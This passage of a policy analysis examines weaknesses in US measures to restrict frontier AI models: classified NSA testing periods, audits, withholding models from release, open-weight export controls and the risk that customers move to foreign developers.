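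Only the last measure includes a commitment to end a restriction when someone proves the technology is safe enough. The June order came closest of the measures already used, but Lutnick never published the standard of proof.

Reviews during the access period could become less thorough without any change to the executive order. If the NSA's testers can examine two models properly in 30 days and companies submit six, each model gets a third of the intended work. The agency could reduce its workload by raising the score at which a model counts as covered, and because the test is classified, nobody outside would see the change. Audits under the accord could weaken if companies look for lenient auditors, much as some police officers in Utah waited for lenient judges.

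Companies can also avoid a rule about release by not releasing the model. The 30-day access period concerns models that a developer plans to share with partners, so a company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff may have nothing to submit. It could still use that model to find software flaws or build a successor. The June letter did apply inside Anthropic, but only to bar its foreign employees. The superintelligence bill and OpenAI's proposed limits would cover unreleased models because both apply to building a model.

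None of these measures can recall an open-weight model once it has been released. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce the risk from such models, but only if they are applied at the right points. A voluntary American accord also does not extend to foreign developers, and an American ban would not stop them from building superintelligence unless their own governments adopted one too.

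Restrictions on American models may send customers to those developers. After the June shutdown, some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it showed why the European Union needs its own AI. If foreign customers move to models with weaker safeguards, a licence order could reduce the use of Fable but increase the risk the order was meant to control.
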